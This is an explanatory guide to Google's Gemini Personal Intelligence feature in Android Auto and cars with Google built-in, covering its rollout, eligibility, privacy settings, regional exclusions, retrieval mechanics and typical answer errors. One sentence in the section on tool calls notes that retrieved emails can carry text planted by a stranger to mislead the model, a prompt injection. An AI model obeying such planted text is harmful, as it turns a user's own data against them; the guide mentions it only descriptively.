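# Gemini in cars and its connection to Gmail, Photos and Maps

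## What Google announced in October 2026

On 20 October 2026, Google began bringing Personal Intelligence, an optional feature of its AI assistant Gemini, into cars. A driver who turns it on can ask a question aloud, and Gemini can use their Gmail, Calendar, Photos, Maps, YouTube and Search data together to answer it.

The launch covered only Android Auto, the software that puts a connected Android phone's apps on the car's screen. *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Personal Intelligence would reach cars with Google built-in, which have Google's apps and assistant installed in the car itself, "in the coming months". Google gave no more specific date. *Android Auto Just Got A Big New Update Drivers Should Know About* (Bizzaco, 2026), published two days after the launch, said the update affects both groups of drivers, which could lead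 owners of built-in cars to look for a feature Google had not yet released there. A built-in car can also have Gemini without Personal Intelligence. Google lists Gemini as available for these cars, subject to the manufacturer, language, region and data plan, but the assistant arrived in them months before Google promised them Personal Intelligence.

### Gemini and the two kinds of car

The name Gemini covers both the assistant and the family of language models that runs it. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a vast amount of existing text. In the car, Gemini replaces Google Assistant, an older voice assistant that worked best when the driver remembered the right command. Kim (2025), in *Gemini is here for Android Auto*, presented freedom from set phrases as the main benefit, saying that drivers can talk normally, change a text message halfway through dictating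 it, and ask follow-up questions. Kim directs product and user experience for Android in cars at Google, so this is the company's own account. The driver starts Gemini by saying "Hey Google", pressing the microphone button on the screen, or holding down the voice button on the steering wheel.

With Android Auto, the assistant runs on the phone and appears on the car's screen. The permissions the owner has given Gemini on the phone are therefore the natural starting point for what it can do in the car.

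Google built-in first appeared in cars in 2020. Its apps run on the car's own infotainment system, and Google's *Driving just got more productive — and fun — with Gemini and more* described the phone as optional. The driver signs in to a Google account in the car, which connects to the internet through a mobile data plan. Because Google worked with carmakers on the installation, Gemini can also provide information about the car and operate some of its controls. For example, according to *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026), Gemini can report how much charge an electric car will have left on arrival, answer questions using the manufacturer's manual, and turn on the heater and defroster when the driver says it is foggy and freezing. The details vary by brand and model.

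Those abilities work without Personal Intelligence or a phone. According to Bizzaco, Personal Intelligence will give personalized answers in built-in cars only when the user is in the car with their phone paired to it. Someone who bought a built-in car partly to stop depending on a phone will still need one for these answers.

Kim (2026) reported in *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android* that more than 250 million cars are compatible with Android Auto, and that Google built-in is available in more than 100 car models from 16 brands. Neither figure counts people who use Gemini or Personal Intelligence. The Android Auto figure includes compatible cars whose owners have only ever connected an iPhone. The built-in figure counts models, whose sales can vary widely, so it doesn't show how many cars with Google built-in are on the road.

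The 250 million figure also looks more like a round minimum than a new count. Google used it in May 2025, Kim repeated it that November, and it was unchanged in May 2026. The built-in figure roughly doubled in that year, from "more than 50" models in May 2025.

### How the feature reached the car

Gemini in cars and Personal Intelligence began as separate projects. Google brought them together only in October 2026, after about a year and a half of staggered releases:

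- 13 May 2025: Google announces Gemini for cars. Android Auto is to come first and Google built-in after it, according to Android Authority's *Google shows off Gemini for Android Auto and cars with Google Built-in* (2025).
- 20 November 2025: Gemini starts to reach Android Auto around the world, in 45 languages, for people who have already switched from Google Assistant to Gemini on their phones.
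- 14 January 2026: Google launches Personal Intelligence in the United States as a beta, meaning a version still under test. It works on phones and on the web, for subscribers to two paid plans. SiliconANGLE's *Google expands availability of its Personal Intelligence tool* (2026) has the prices: $19.99 a month for AI Pro and $249.99 for AI Ultra.
- 17 March 2026: Google opens the feature to people in the United States who pay nothing, as the company announced in Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026).
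- 30 April 2026: Gemini starts to replace Google Assistant in cars with Google built-in, in US English first. Older cars get it through a software update.
- September 2026: Google starts to remove Google Assistant from phones and from Android Auto.
- 20 October 2026: Personal Intelligence starts to reach Android Auto.

Google's earlier rollouts give some idea of what "in the coming months" means for built-in cars. In May 2025 Google used the same phrase about Gemini on Android Auto, and the rollout began six months later. Google promised Gemini for built-in cars, including the Lincoln Nautilus, the Renault R5 and the Honda Passport, before the end of 2025. That rollout began on the last day of April 2026, four months late. That day, Agnihotri promised that drivers of built-in cars would be able to reach their information in Gmail and Calendar "in the near future". Nearly six months later,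 Google was still describing Personal Intelligence in those cars as something to come. This is a short record to extrapolate from, and Personal Intelligence is a bigger step than the Gmail access Agnihotri promised. Still, the feature seems more likely to reach built-in cars in 2027 than by the end of 2026.

Each of these dates marks the start of a rollout, and Google tends to release features to some users well before others. When Gemini came to Android Auto in November 2025, Google expected the rollout to take months. Kim did not call the assistant widely available there until May 2026.

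Until the September change, drivers who were uneasy about Gemini could stay with Google Assistant. They lose that option as Google withdraws the older assistant, but they can still choose how much Gemini may read, because Personal Intelligence is off until the user turns it on.

### What Gemini can do now that it could not do before

Gemini could already search a driver's Gmail when it reached Android Auto in November 2025, eleven months before the October 2026 announcement. In one of Kim's examples, a driver who has booked a hotel thinks the address is in an email and asks Gemini to find it and navigate there. Gemini could also summarize unread messages, check Google Calendar or Samsung Calendar, and add to notes and to-do lists in Google and Samsung apps.

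In the hotel request, the driver asks for the address of tonight's hotel and tells Gemini to look in their email. Gemini therefore only has to find one fact in one app and pass it to Maps.

Personal Intelligence decides where to look for information. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, described two strengths, which often work together: finding a specific detail in something like an email or a photo, and reasoning across several sources. Woodward, a Google vice president who runs the Gemini app, gave the example of a visit to a tyre shop. Asked about tyres for the family's 2019 Honda minivan, Gemini suggested one set for daily driving and another for all weathers, and mentioned road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos. It then read the van's licence plate number from a photo and identified the exact version of the van from Gmail. Any chatbot can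 look up tyre sizes, as Woodward pointed out, but Gemini added details from the family's own records, and Woodward did not have to name the app that held each one.

An anecdote from the person selling the product is weak evidence of how often the feature works, but it illustrates well what Google means by it, and the same pattern applies in the car. One of Bizzaco's example questions was what time the movie starts. The driver doesn't name the film or an app, so Gemini would have to work out which film they mean, perhaps from a booking in Gmail or an entry in Calendar. If the driver then asks about traffic on the way to the theater, without naming it, Gemini would also have to work out which theater, perhaps from past destinations in Maps.

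People who had connected apps to Gemini before January 2026 kept those connections, but with what Woodward called "limited features, like basic information retrieval" (looking up stored data), until they chose to move to the new feature, Personal Intelligence. When a user starts turning on Personal Intelligence, the old connections switch off and the user chooses again which apps to connect.

Since the rollout that began in November 2025, drivers using Android Auto have been able to get an address from an email if they say that it is in an email. The October 2026 announcement added support for vaguer questions and for answers that combine information from two or three apps. Drivers who name the source have a fair idea of where the answer came from. If Gemini chooses the source instead, it can pick an old booking or the wrong cinema, and the driver may not be able to tell from the answer.

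### Magic Cue and Gemini Intelligence

Google has a second feature for the car that reads personal data, called Magic Cue. In May 2026 Kim announced that it would come to Android Auto "later this year" for people whose phones have Gemini Intelligence, a package of Android features in which the assistant anticipates what users need and carries out tasks for them. Despite the similar name, Gemini Intelligence is separate from Personal Intelligence.

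When a friend texts the driver to ask for an address, Magic Cue searches the driver's text messages, email or calendar for it and offers a reply that the driver can send with one tap. Unlike Personal Intelligence, in which Gemini answers the driver's own questions, Magic Cue makes suggestions without being asked, and the information goes to another person if the driver accepts. A mistake in a Magic Cue reply would therefore mislead the friend or tell them something the driver wanted to keep private.

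Kim announced food ordering as part of the same package. A driver could ask for their usual fish tacos from the delivery service DoorDash, double the order, and confirm it with a tap.

The two do overlap. Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes a form-filling tool in the package that uses Personal Intelligence. But a phone without Gemini Intelligence will still not get Magic Cue in the car after the October launch.

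### What Google did not publish

Google launched Personal Intelligence in cars without saying how many people use it, how often its answers are right, or whether anyone had tested its effect on driving.

Accuracy figures are probably the most important omission for someone deciding whether to rely on the feature. When it launched outside the car in January, Woodward wrote that Google had tested it extensively but had not eliminated errors, and warned that it might give inaccurate answers or connect unrelated topics. Woodward did not say how often either happens. The warning would fit an error rate of one answer in a hundred or one in ten, and those rates would call for quite different habits on the road.

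Google's posts about its car software often mention keeping drivers focused on the road. Kim, for example, described Android Auto's purpose as making time behind the wheel "as safe, helpful and fun as possible", but Google offered no measurements from drivers to accompany this aim. Bizzaco was more careful, writing that tools like this one "may" help people keep their eyes on the road. A spoken answer saves the driver from searching an inbox at a red light, but it could also prompt questions that the driver would otherwise have left until they parked. Nothing Google released with the feature shows which effect is larger.

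## Checking whether you can use it and turning it on

Personal Intelligence is linked to a Google account, and drivers using Android Auto set it up on a phone or computer. If it is missing in the car, the cause is usually the account, the country or a setting, and the driver can check all three at home.

### Who can get it

It makes sense to check the requirements in this order, because a failure early in the list makes the later ones irrelevant:

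1. The car must support Android Auto, and the phone must run Android. Google includes Android Auto with the phone, so there is nothing to download. Some cars support it only by cable, and the manufacturer can confirm whether a model also works wirelessly.
2. Gemini must be the assistant on the phone. Google's *How to use Gemini on Android Auto* offers a quick test: when the driver starts the assistant, a spark icon appears on the car's screen if it is Gemini. Google Assistant showed a multicolored dot or a microphone.
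3. The driver must be signed in to Gemini with a personal Google account.
4. The driver must be at least 18.
5. The driver must be in a country where Google offers both Android Auto and Personal Intelligence, and must use a language that Gemini supports there.

The account is the easiest of these requirements to get wrong. Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps* allows some work accounts to use Gemini itself, but Google's *Personal Intelligence* excludes business, enterprise and education accounts from the personal feature. Someone signed in with a work account could therefore see the spark icon and talk to Gemini, but never get an answer that uses their personal data. Switching to a personal account fixes that, but Gemini will then search the personal inbox and calendar, so it will not find meetings that are only in a work calendar.

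An iPhone owner can use Personal Intelligence on the phone but not through Android Auto, which needs an Android phone.

Old instructions still in circulation also cause confusion because they list requirements Google has since relaxed. In March 2026 Google still required users to be in the United States, pay for a Google AI plan and have Gemini set to English. It dropped the payment requirement for Americans that same month, and in April, as Android Authority reported, it opened the feature to most of the world in every language Gemini supports.

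"Most of the world" excludes the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Android Auto is available in Switzerland, the UK and much of the EEA, so drivers there can have Gemini in the car without Personal Intelligence. They may still be able to connect some apps to Gemini in the older, more limited way, but the list of apps varies by country. Nigeria is not on Google's list of Android Auto countries, so a driver there would fail the country check even if Google made Personal Intelligence available there.

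### Why those places are excluded

Google gave no reason in its announcement for excluding some places. Hall (2026), in *Android Auto just got more intelligent*, blamed "regulatory hurdles". The technology site How-To Geek pointed to the EU's Digital Markets Act and similar laws elsewhere. That is a reasonable first guess, but it fits some of the excluded places much better than others.

The Digital Markets Act is a 2022 law that puts extra duties on the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. In September 2023 the European Commission named Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a gatekeeper for eight services, including Search, Maps, YouTube and Android. Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from one of these services with personal data from its other services, or using it in another service that it provides separately, unless the user has been given a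 specific choice and has consented.

Personal Intelligence combines data from different services and also uses data from one service in another. For example, Gemini might combine a booking in Gmail with a past destination in Maps to answer a question about tonight's film. It uses one service's data in another when it looks through someone's YouTube history to suggest something to play.

So the law covers the feature but doesn't ban it. Google could offer Personal Intelligence in the EU with proper consent, and it already says that users choose whether to turn it on. The difficulty is probably what counts as proper consent. The Act's standard for consent comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Consent given through a single button that connects every app at once might not be specific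 enough.

If a user refuses, Article 5(2) also bars the gatekeeper from asking again for the same purpose more than once in a year. In Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, Brady Snyder described getting several invitations on different devices within weeks of the January launch. If he had formally refused the first one, repeating it in the EU would have been risky for Google.

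Article 5(2) may not be the whole explanation, even in the EU, for two reasons. Google has had a working consent system there since 2024, when it began asking users which of its services could share data with each other. The Commission also did not designate Gmail or Google Photos as gatekeeper services, so a reduced version that used only Gmail, Calendar and Photos seems to fall outside the article's wording. Google has not offered one, perhaps because it considers a reduced version not worth building or is also worried about the GDPR. Either way, the Act explains a delay in the EU better than a permanent absence.

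The argument is weaker for the United Kingdom, where the Digital Markets Act does not apply. Under the UK's own law for large technology firms, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority first designates a firm and then writes rules for it. These can include a rule against using data unfairly, but nothing like Article 5(2) applies automatically. The authority designated Google in general search in October 2025 but left the Gemini assistant out of that designation, while keeping the question under review. I infer that Google may be waiting to see what rules it gets, and that it may also be treating the UK like the EU because the UK kept a data protection law very close to the GDPR.

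Switzerland is in neither the EU nor the EEA and has no counterpart to the Digital Markets Act, though it has had a modern data protection law in force since September 2023. Another explanation may be the way Google organizes its business. According to a copy of Gemini's privacy notice kept by ConductAtlas, Google Ireland provides Gemini in the EEA and Switzerland, and the American company, Google LLC, provides it everywhere else. If Google launches features provider by provider, Switzerland would have to wait for the EU whatever Swiss law required. This too is a guess, and it doesn't apply to the UK, where Google LLC provides Gemini.

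Nigeria's exclusion is the hardest to explain. Android Authority listed only the EEA, Switzerland and the UK as exceptions in April, but Nigeria was on Google's list by September. Either the April report left it out or Google added it later. Nigeria has had a data protection act since 2023, and in July 2024 its competition and consumer agency fined Meta $220 million in a case that included how WhatsApp shared users' data. A company planning to combine personal data from several services would have noticed that case, but no public evidence connects it to Google's decision.

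Data protection law in general doesn't explain all the exclusions either, since Brazil has a law modeled closely on the GDPR and Google did not exclude it. Google seems to be cautious where it sees legal risk, though a specific legal text supports this explanation only in the EU. Drivers in the excluded places therefore have no particular ruling or deadline to watch for.

### Turning it on

The setup takes a few minutes on the phone:

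1. Open the Gemini app and check that the profile picture belongs to the right personal account.
2. If an invitation to Personal Intelligence appears, tap "Get started". If not, tap the profile picture, then "Personal Intelligence", then "Connected Apps".
3. Connect all the available apps, or choose them one at a time.
4. Follow any further instructions on the screen.

Personal Intelligence also requires you to first turn on Keep Activity, the setting that saves conversations with Gemini. With Keep Activity off, Gemini on an Android phone can still make calls, send messages and control the phone, but it can't use even the public information in Google Maps.

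Some people who meet all the conditions still get no invitation. In March, Google advised them to connect Google Workspace and Google Photos manually in the Connected Apps settings and complete the extra steps required for each.

Connected Apps has four main switches for personal data, and each depends on a setting elsewhere in the Google account. The settings below come from Google's March instructions, and the uses are examples of what a driver might ask.

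| Switch | What it could add in the car | Setting it depends on | What the driver loses with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace (Gmail, Calendar, Drive) | The address of a booked hotel, the time on a ticket, the place of the next appointment | Smart features in other Google products | Answers about bookings and appointments |
| Google Photos | A licence plate number, the town where the family stopped last summer | Face Groups, with the user's own face selected, and Estimate missing locations | Details that exist only in pictures |
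| Search services (Search, Maps, Shopping) | A restaurant the driver looked up last week | Web & App Activity | Answers based on past searches and places |
| YouTube | The name of a video the driver watched yesterday | YouTube History | Answers based on viewing history |

The third column shows why someone who turned off Web & App Activity years ago, perhaps for privacy, can switch on Search services in Gemini and still get nothing personal from it.

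For most drivers, Google Workspace is the most important connection to turn on. Drivers tend to ask where they are going and when they have to be there, and the answers are usually in an email or a calendar entry. Photos takes the longest to set up and is probably the least useful day to day in a car. It also requires Face Groups, which sorts pictures by the faces in them, and some people will not want that just to look up a licence plate occasionally.

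With Search services off, Gemini can still find a petrol station or start navigation, because it can use public information from Google Search and Maps without access to anyone's history. However, it can't look up which petrol station the driver used last time.

The switches also give less choice than "choose your apps" suggests. Gmail and Calendar share one, so a driver can't use these settings to let Gemini see appointments but not email. Maps and Search share another. The name "Google Workspace" may also put people off, because Google's product for employers has the same name. In Connected Apps on a personal account, it means the user's own Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

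Drivers who want Gemini to know only a few personal facts can write them under Instructions for Gemini, on the Personal Intelligence page, without connecting any apps. Snyder kept the app connections off and had already told Gemini some useful facts, such as a girlfriend's name and phone number. A licence plate number or the address of a regular garage would work the same way. Drivers have to think of each fact in advance, but they know exactly what they have told Gemini.

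### A choice made on the phone, used in the car

Personal Intelligence is off by default, but a user has to turn it on only once. People who had connected their apps on the phone before October 2026 had the feature in Android Auto when it arrived, without being asked again. Google says the feature works across the web, Android and iOS once enabled, so someone who turned it on from a laptop in the spring could hear Gemini mention their hotel booking while driving in the autumn.

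The technology site Ars Technica criticized this arrangement, saying some drivers may not know they have opted in. Google's position, as Woodward stated in January, is that users choose to turn the feature on, decide which apps to connect, and can turn it off at any time.

Woodward's description is accurate, but it is about phones and computers and was written nine months before the feature reached the car. Someone could sensibly let an assistant search their email when they are alone with a screen, but refuse to let it speak the results aloud with a colleague in the passenger seat.

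Google was more careful in January, when it made people with older app connections choose again. It may have seen no need to ask when Gemini moved into cars because the move involved no new access to data. Still, asking once on the phone when the feature first reached Android Auto would have taken little effort and removed the doubt.

Nobody has published a figure for how many drivers are unaware of their setting, but Snyder's experience suggests that some are. Snyder, who covers Android for a living, decided against Personal Intelligence and then discovered that part of it was on anyway.

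The setting for past Gemini chats lets Gemini use earlier conversations to shape its answers. It used to be a separate feature called Personal Context, but in January Google moved it to the Personal Intelligence page, where it has its own switch. It is on by default, even for people who answer "Not now" to the invitation. So a driver who has never connected an app could still get an answer in the car that draws on something they typed to Gemini at home.

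The setting matters even more to someone who connects an app and then changes their mind. Switching off Google Workspace stops Gemini from looking in Gmail, but if an earlier chat mentions a hotel booking, Gemini might still use that chat. Google advises both disconnecting the app and deleting the chats that contain the information.

Users can also turn personalization off for a single chat from the Tools menu in the Gemini app, but it comes back on with the next new chat. To keep personalization off in the car, the driver needs to disconnect the apps and turn off past chats on the Personal Intelligence page. That page has no option to disconnect the apps in Android Auto while keeping them connected on the phone.

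### Cars with Google built-in

When Personal Intelligence reaches cars with Google built-in, owners will have a separate switch for it in the car and will need their phone with them to get personal answers. If somebody borrows the car and the owner's phone stays at home, Gemini should not answer from the owner's email.

The separate switch partly addresses Ars Technica's objection, because it lets people make a different choice for the car. It will do more if it is off by default, since people would then have to choose to turn it on. If it is on by default, it would mostly help people who already know it is there.

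In the meantime, these owners can set up Gemini itself. Google asks them to sign in to a personal account on the car's display and wait for a prompt offering the upgrade from Google Assistant. According to Google's *Chat with Gemini in your car*, they can also switch manually by opening "Settings" on the car's screen, then "Google", then "Assistant", and selecting Gemini. If Gemini isn't listed, the car's software may need an update. If it is still missing after that, they can ask the manufacturer.

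### A check while parked

A driver can check in five minutes, while parked, whether the settings work as intended. Google advises making changes to Gemini in cars with Google built-in only when parked, and the same caution makes sense with a phone.

1. On the phone, open the Personal Intelligence page in Gemini. Confirm the account, look at each switch under Connected Apps, and decide whether past chats should be on.
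2. Connect the phone to the car, start the assistant and look for the spark icon.
3. Ask for something you already know and that is in only one connected app, such as the time of a dentist's appointment in Calendar. Choose an entry that is at least a week old, because changes in a connected app can take days to affect Gemini's answers.
4. If Gemini doesn't mention where it found the answer, ask it. Google designed it to try to name its sources, and this is a good moment to learn how that sounds.
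5. If you left an app off, ask for something that only that app contains and that you have never discussed with Gemini. It should fail to find it.

An ordinary request is a better test than Gemini Live, the mode for open-ended conversation that starts when the driver says "Let's talk Live". In March Google did not offer Personal Intelligence in Live chats, so a failure there might have nothing to do with the settings. If an ordinary request fails, the first thing to check is whether the phone and the car are using the same personal account, followed by the settings in the third column of the table.

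## How Gemini finds an answer in your email, photos and maps

To answer a personal question, Gemini has to find a few relevant items among years of email, photos and searches while the driver waits. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, January 2026) explains how the Gemini app does this with Gemini 3, Google's newest models at the time. Google has documented the details only for the app, but Android Auto very probably works the same way, because the assistant runs from the phone and follows the same Personal Intelligence settings.

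### Looking things up with tool calls

Gemini has to look things up in the driver's Gmail and Photos after the driver asks because, as Woodward wrote, Google does not train it directly on anyone's Gmail or Photos library.

Gemini searches your email, photos and maps through tool calls. A language model can only produce text, so to use Gmail it writes a short request in a set format, such as a search for flight bookings in October. Other software recognizes the request, runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then answers, or requests another search if the first one wasn't enough. Some tool calls carry out an action instead of fetching information, such as starting navigation in Maps.

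Requests for personal data go to what Venkatachary calls the Personal Intelligence engine, which searches the user's connected apps and returns selected items for the model to read. Those items can include an email in which a stranger has planted text to mislead the model, an attack known as prompt injection.

The paper's main example is a user who wants a list of restaurants near their hotel for a coming trip. Gemini would handle it roughly like this:

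1. The model works out what it needs: where the hotel is, when the user arrives and what they like to eat.
2. It calls the engine to search recent emails for the trip, and older restaurant bookings for the user's tastes.
3. The engine returns the items that seem relevant.
4. The model combines them, perhaps with places the user has saved or mentioned in past chats, and writes its recommendations.

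The user doesn't name an app. Before Personal Intelligence, people could type "@Gmail" in the Gemini app to find their flight details.

Gemini needs public information about the restaurants near the hotel as well as the user's personal data, because the user has probably never been to most of them. Many questions people ask in the car require both kinds of information.

*Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* (Leong, 2026) describes a simpler request, in which a driver asks Gemini to take them to their doctor's appointment. Gemini finds the address in a calendar invitation, calculates the route and starts navigation. The request depends on only one personal fact, the address, which is either right or wrong. A list of restaurants has no single right answer, so it would be much harder for a driver to notice if Gemini had missed a relevant email.

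### Searching by meaning

An ordinary keyword search looks for emails that contain the words in the question. That works well for a booking reference, but people often describe things in words that differ from those in their emails. A driver might ask "Where am I staying tonight?" when the hotel's email reads "We have booked your room at the Marlow Inn", which shares no words with the question.

Dense retrieval avoids this problem by comparing meanings. A separate model converts each text or image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and is trained to give similar embeddings to items with similar meanings. The search then compares the question's embedding with the stored ones and returns the items that match best.

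The table illustrates the comparison with invented lists of two numbers, though real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands. Each score is the product of the first numbers in the question's and the email's lists, plus the product of the second numbers.

| Text | Embedding | Score against the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Where am I staying tonight?" (the question) | 0.8, 0.6 | |
| "We have booked your room at the Marlow Inn" | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.96 |
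| "We have cancelled your room at the Marlow Inn" | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.92 |
| "Your electricity bill is ready" | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.28 |

The search easily separates the hotel from the electricity bill, but the cancellation scores almost as high as the booking because both emails are about the same room. The score reflects whether an email is on the right subject, so an outdated email can still score high. If the search returns both emails, the model can use their text to determine that the cancellation overrides the booking. If it returns only the booking, nothing in that email tells the model that the room was cancelled.

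Venkatachary wrote that retrieval in Personal Intelligence builds on Google's research on search and dense retrieval, including its Gemini Embeddings models, but did not explain how the engine combines these methods. Many search systems use both keywords and embeddings because keywords work better for exact strings such as flight numbers.

A photo of a car in a driveway may have no caption to search. Some embedding models can give a picture and a written description similar lists of numbers, so a search for "our van" could find the photo. Google asks people to turn on face grouping and estimates of missing locations in Google Photos, which suggests that the engine also uses who is in a picture and where it was taken. Once the right photo is found, the model can read details in it, such as the licence plate. In January, Google was still testing answers that show the user a particular photo,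 because of the extra risk of mistakes.

Systems like this usually compute the embeddings of stored items in advance, which makes the search fast. A new email then becomes searchable only after the system has processed it. That may be one reason Google warns that changes in a connected app can take days to affect Gemini's answers.

### Why Gemini can't read everything

An inbox is usually too big to give the model in full, though doing so would be safer than selecting emails beforehand. Models read text in tokens, pieces of about three-quarters of a word, and each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. Gemini 3 had a window of 1 million tokens.

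As an illustration, take an inbox of 50,000 emails that average 200 words each:

- The whole inbox contains 10 million words, or about 13 million tokens. That is 13 times what Gemini 3 could read at once.
- A full window would hold about 3,750 of the emails. For someone who gets 20 emails a day, that covers roughly the last six months.
- Twenty emails contain 4,000 words, or about 5,300 tokens. They take up around half of one percent of the window.

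The figure of 20 emails is an assumption, because Google hasn't published how many items the engine usually returns. According to Venkatachary, a person's emails and photos alone often exceed the window "by orders of magnitude", meaning a hundred times or more.

Reading only the latest six months would be enough to find tonight's hotel but not the town where the family stopped last summer. It would also be expensive. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports December prices for developers starting at $4 per million tokens of text sent to Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. At that rate, reading the whole inbox would cost about $53 per question, if it fitted in the model's input, compared with about two cents for the 20 emails. Google's own costs are presumably lower, but the ratio would be similar.

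Google selects and condenses personal data so that the relevant part fits in the model's context window, a technique it calls context packing. Venkatachary described it as a way to "dynamically identify and synthesize" information for the model's working memory. This wording suggests that the selection changes with each question and that the model sometimes gets a summary in place of the original email. A summary saves space but can lose details. For example, "flying to Denver on Friday" would be enough to suggest a packing list, but not to look up a gate.

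Selecting relevant emails works better for finding a single fact than for counting. To find tonight's hotel, the engine needs to return one good email out of 50,000. To count the driver's flights last year, it needs to return emails covering every flight. If it returns only 20 emails when the driver took 30 flights, the total will probably be too low. Venkatachary lists incomplete information as a known problem with the feature. A count, or an answer like "you have no emails about that", is therefore less reliable than a specific detail that Gemini has found.

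### One request, step by step: the flight gate

Leong also gave the example of a driver on the way to the airport who asks two things at once: "What's my flight gate? And is my flight on time?"

Google hasn't published the steps Gemini takes here. The January paper suggests something like this:

1. The model works out that both questions depend on which flight the driver means.
2. It asks the engine to search Gmail and Calendar. The results might include a booking confirmation, a check-in reminder, a receipt for airport parking and last year's booking for the same route.
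3. The model compares the dates with today's date, chooses a flight, and takes the airline, flight number and departure airport from the email.
4. It uses those details to look up the flight in a live source.
5. It puts the results together in a short answer, such as: "Your flight to Denver leaves from gate B12 and is running 25 minutes late."

The email and the live source do different jobs, and neither can replace the other.

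| What Gemini needs | Where it must come from | Why the other source isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, flight number, date and departure airport | Booking email or calendar entry | Public flight data doesn't show which flight the driver booked |
| Current gate | Live flight data | Airlines usually assign gates close to departure and can change them later |
| Whether the flight is on time | Live flight data | The email gives only the time the airline planned when it sent the message |

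Google Search already shows flight status, so it is the most likely live source, though neither Leong nor the January paper names one. If the driver gives the flight number, Gemini doesn't need to search email, so it should be able to answer even with Google Workspace disconnected, as long as it can reach the live source.

Suppose a driver booked a 6 p.m. flight, and the airline later moved them to one at 4 p.m. Both emails are in the inbox, but Gemini uses the older one. It then looks up the 6 p.m. flight and correctly reports that it is on time and leaves from gate B12. If the driver trusts this answer, they could arrive two hours late for their new flight. The risk is greater when the change is recent, because the new email may not be searchable yet.

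The live lookup can also go wrong even when the booking is right. Airlines often use the same flight number every day. If a driver asks at 11 p.m. about a flight that leaves at 12:30 a.m., a search for today's flight with that number could return the one that left at 12:30 that morning. Gemini would then give the gate for the earlier flight.

Sometimes the live source has no gate yet, and Gemini should say that the airline hasn't assigned one. It might instead repeat an old gate from an emailed boarding pass, or hallucinate one, which means presenting a false statement as fact. Either answer would sound as certain to the driver as a gate from live data.

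Errors also become more likely when an answer depends on several steps. As a hypothetical example, if Gemini chose the right booking 95% of the time and independently found the right live record 95% of the time, it would get both right only about 90% of the time.

### Why personal answers take longer

The flight question requires at least two searches, and the second can't start until the first returns a flight number. The model also has to read the results and choose between them before it answers. A driver who asks how far the airport is from the city centre can get an answer without any of these steps.

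Venkatachary presented this as a trade-off between speed and quality. The system first separates general questions from personal ones. It answers general questions quickly but takes longer over personal ones so that it can search the user's data and reason about it. The paper doesn't give times in seconds for either.

Small differences in wording can determine whether a question is general or personal. Gemini can answer "Is there a pharmacy open near here?" with public information alone, but to answer "Is my pharmacy open?" it has to find out which pharmacy the driver uses. If it treats the second question as general, the driver gets a quick answer about the wrong pharmacy. If it treats the first as personal, the driver waits longer and may hear only about the pharmacy they usually visit.

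With more time, Gemini can make more checks, though this doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the flight example, one more search for messages from the airline might find the change to 4 p.m. Google has to decide how often a search like that is worth the wait. The best balance may differ in a car, because a driver coming up to a junction may need an answer sooner than someone planning a holiday on a laptop.

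The phone app can show a label such as "Personalizing" while Gemini works on a personal question. As of January, people using the "Thinking" or "Pro" models could also choose "Answer now" to get a faster reply. Google has documented both features only for the app. In the car, Gemini will probably take longer to respond to a personal question, but a pause doesn't necessarily mean that it didn't pick up the question.

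### Which model answers in the car

Google does not appear to have named the model that serves cars. It has changed the models in the phone app several times since the January paper, including just before and after the launch on Android Auto:

- On 9 October, Google began limiting people without a paid plan to Flash-Lite, its lightest model, according to Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*. AI Plus subscribers also keep Flash, the next model up. Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*, reported the switch for free users along with new settings for how much the model thinks before it answers.
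- On 13 October, AI Pro and Ultra subscribers got a newer model, as Google announced in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026).
- On 10 November, AI Ultra subscribers got Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had first given to a group of cybersecurity defenders. Keverenge put the starting price of AI Ultra at $100 a month, well below the price in January.

Because Android Auto runs the assistant from the phone, the model a driver gets in the car might depend on their plan. Google could also use one fast model for all spoken requests, on every plan. Woodward said at the January launch that Personal Intelligence worked with every model in the app's menu, so it would fit either arrangement.

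A stronger model would probably help most with choosing between items, such as identifying that an airline's second email replaces the first. It couldn't use an email that the engine never returned, although it might be better at detecting when to search again. A larger context window wouldn't remove the need to select items, because even one ten times the size of Gemini 3's would be too small for the inbox in the example.

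The engine may also have changed since January. Venkatachary said Google was still researching retrieval and the use of long context, so details such as how much data Gemini reads for each question could already be different. A good answer in the phone app therefore doesn't guarantee drivers the same answer in the car. They can compare the two by asking the same question in both while parked.

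## Asking for things on the road and checking the answers

Besides the flight gate, Google's example requests for the car include a restaurant on the route that suits the driver's usual preferences, "Take me to my doctor's appointment", directions to the car wash in a photo from last week, and the coffee shop the driver discussed with Gemini yesterday. Each request depends on a different kind of personal data, so they tend to fail in different ways.

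In Google's January paper on the feature, Venkatachary listed eight known kinds of mistake: giving a personal interest too much weight, mistaking another person's tastes for the user's, missing relevant information, confusing dates, misreading family relationships, missing major changes such as a divorce, treating a cancelled booking as live, and overlooking corrections. The paper doesn't give a rate for any of them.

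### A restaurant that suits your usual preferences

For this request, Gemini needs the current route, public restaurant listings with opening hours, and some evidence of what the driver likes, which could come from booking emails, past searches or earlier chats.

The most likely mistake is overpersonalization, which means giving a personal detail too much weight. Venkatachary's example was a coffee lover who asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Similarly, if a driver has booked five sushi dinners this year, Gemini might send them 15 minutes off the motorway to a sushi bar when several good places are closer.

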